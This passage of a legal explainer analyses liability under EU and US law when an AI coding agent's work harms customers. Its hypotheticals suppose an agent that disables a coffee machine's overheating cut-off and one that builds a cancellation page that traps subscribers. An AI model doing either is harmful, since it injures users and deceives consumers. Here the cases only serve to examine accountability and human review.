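Suppose the coffee company also sells an internet-connected coffee machine, and a coding agent writes an update that disables the overheating cut-off. A customer burns her hand and loses €2,000 in wages, her worktop needs €1,500 of repairs, and the €400 machine is ruined. She could claim €3,500 under the directive for the wages and repairs, but she would have to recover the price of the machine under other law, such as her contract with the shop. A member who can't cancel her subscription has lost only money, so she has no claim under the directive.

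The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult if she had to explain what the agent did. The directive makes proof easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the prompt, the agent's log and the test results. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

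A company can't avoid liability by showing that it reviewed the product carefully. The closest defence is an exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and member states can exclude it for some products. The exemption depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the company can't claim it on the grounds that its own reviewer had only six minutes. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the machine left the factory, if a software update under its control caused the defect.

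The company that made the AI model could also be liable if the model is a defective component of the product, for example if it controls the temperature in the customer's kitchen. A coding agent that only wrote the update is less likely to count as a component, because the product contains the code the agent wrote but not the agent itself. Courts haven't yet had a chance to settle this. If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

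### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but it doesn't apply to most design and coding work. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
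- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these rules resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but they cover conflicts of interest less fully, so a product manager with a target for reducing customer churn could satisfy them.

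The wording on automation bias is also modest. It refers to enabling people to remain aware of the bias, which doesn't ensure that they resist it. In the experiment with samples of dark and light cells, people who had been warned about the AI's errors still adopted some of its mistakes.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

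Building a shop's website isn't on the list, so a coding agent that does this isn't a high-risk system. The finished cancellation page is ordinary code, not an AI system. Article 14 will apply if the product itself contains high-risk AI. For example, a team that uses a coding agent to build a tool for ranking job applicants will have to let recruiters oversee the tool's rankings. Article 14 still won't require anyone to review the agent's code, though other parts of the act require the developer to manage risks and test the tool.

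### Whether documented review reduces liability

Whether a record of human review helps a company depends mainly on whether the claim requires proof of fault or knowledge.

| Legal action | Depends on fault or knowledge? | What a review record could change |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order to stop a deceptive practice | No | Little |
| Civil penalty under ROSCA | Yes | Could show an honest mistake, or that the company knew |
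| EU order to stop an unfair practice | No | Little |
| ADA order to make a website accessible | No | Little, unless it shows that the site works |
| Claim under the new Product Liability Directive | No | Not a defence, but the company may have to disclose it |
| Negligence claim | Yes | Could show reasonable care, or the lack of it |

Taking care can affect a company's penalty even where it is no defence. When a US court sets a civil penalty, it must consider the company's degree of culpability. A company that tested its cancellation page, missed a fault and corrected it after the first complaint will probably pay less than one that never tested its page.

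The content of the record matters more than its existence. An entry stating that a named tester cancelled a membership using only a keyboard, with the date and result, is good evidence that the company took care. A log showing that one person approved 30 changes in three hours suggests hasty review and would help the other side more than the company. A record that the reviewer objected and her manager released the page anyway would help the reviewer but could prove that the company knew about the problem.

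This gives companies a reason to write less down, but in a product liability case, a company with no evidence of testing will struggle to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. The safer course is to act on objections, so that the record shows the company correcting the problem. Courts don't yet seem to have decided how much weight a human review of AI-written code deserves.

### What AI vendors' terms leave to the customer

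Companies that sell AI tools use their contracts to leave most of the risk with customers. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, users must check output for accuracy and suitability, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Business agreements often have similar caps based on fees.

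Suppose the coffee company pays the vendor $200 a month for each of ten developers, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The most the company could recover is 10 × $200 × 12 = $24,000. If the cancellation page costs it $2 million in refunds and penalties, the cap would cover 1.2% of the loss. The company would also have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult when the contract warns that output may be wrong.

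Many vendors promise to defend business customers against claims that generated output infringes copyright. Such a promise wouldn't cover claims over a dark pattern or an unlabelled button, because those aren't copyright claims. A company that wants protection against them would need to negotiate it or buy insurance, and should check the exclusions.

These terms divide the cost between the vendor and the company that signed them, but they don't reduce what the company owes its own customers. The Product Liability Directive also prevents any liable company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. If an AI model is a defective component of the coffee machine, the model's maker can't use the cap to limit what it owes the customer with the burnt hand.

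The directive does let a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small or very small company whose software it builds into its product. A start-up selling a component to the coffee company would have a strong reason to ask for that clause.

### When an employee is personally liable

Most reviewers are unlikely to have to pay for an honest mistake. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and claimants usually sue the employer because it has more money. The employee can also be liable, but some laws protect them. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and German courts normally don't make employees compensate their employer if they were only slightly negligent.

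Seemann points out that if the damage stays inside the organisation, the worst that is likely to happen to the scapegoat is losing their job. That is still serious, and a written record of objections can help the employee dispute a dismissal.

The risk is greater for people who run the business or knowingly take part in deception. In FTC cases, US courts can hold individuals liable if they took part in an unlawful practice or had authority to control it. To make them pay refunds, the FTC generally must show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it.

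In September 2026 the FTC settled a case against the payments company FleetCor and its chief executive, Ronald Clarke, over alleged hidden fees and false claims about savings. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reports that the order imposes a $100 million judgment against both. Clarke ran the company, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to a designer or code reviewer. The individuals the FTC named in the Amazon Prime case were also senior executives.

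People who work for themselves are more exposed to liability. An independent developer who sells an AI-made app under his own name is both the business and the reviewer. Under the Product Liability Directive, an individual can be a manufacturer, and very small businesses are not exempt. A limited company may protect his personal assets, but not from liability for his own fraud.

### The cancellation page in the United States

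Suppose the coffee company has 40 employees and sells to consumers in the US and the EU. The page has been live for three months, and in that time 2,000 American members tried to leave and couldn't. Each paid another $60, for a total of $120,000.

The FTC's strongest claim would be under ROSCA, because the members had no simple way to stop the charges. It wouldn't matter that the agent had designed the page or that a colleague had approved it. The FTC could ask for the $120,000 back. If each member counted as one violation at $50,000, the maximum civil penalty would be $100 million. A court would have to consider the company's ability to pay, and would probably order far less.

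The penalty would depend on what the company knew. Complaints that customer support received and managers ignored would be much more damaging than the brief to keep churn low, which does not prove that the company planned to trap members. New York City could enforce its own rule for any period after 1 October, and members elsewhere might have claims under state law.

A blind member could also sue over the text container that works only with a mouse. If she won, the court might order the company to repair the page and pay her legal fees. In some courts, though, the company could argue that Title III doesn't cover a business that exists only online. If she sued for negligence in California, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but she would still have to prove her loss and the company's lack of care.

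### The cancellation page in the EU

In the EU, a consumer authority could treat the page as an aggressive practice under the 2005 directive, because its lack of an exit is a serious barrier to ending a contract. The authority could seek an order to change the page, and members could seek compensation under national law.

Some countries have stricter rules. Germany has required a cancellation button for most online subscriptions since July 2022. If the button is missing, members can end the contract at any time without notice.

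With 40 employees, the company is too large for the European Accessibility Act's exemption, and the act probably covers the cancellation page as part of its online shop. A national authority could require the company to make the link work from a keyboard and might fine it. The company could hardly call the repair a disproportionate burden, since replacing the text container with a proper button takes a few minutes.

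The newer EU laws would add little. The company isn't an online platform, the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and Article 14 doesn't cover the coding agent. The Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate members for unwanted coffee.

In both the US and Europe, the company would probably pay, and its contract would let it recover little or nothing from the model's vendor. The colleague who approved the page after a few minutes would face little risk from the FTC, because she didn't control the page and didn't know about the trick. The product manager would face more risk if she had tried the page, found that it offered only a pause, and released it anyway. The head of product would face the most risk of the three if she had read the complaints and kept the page because cancellations were down.
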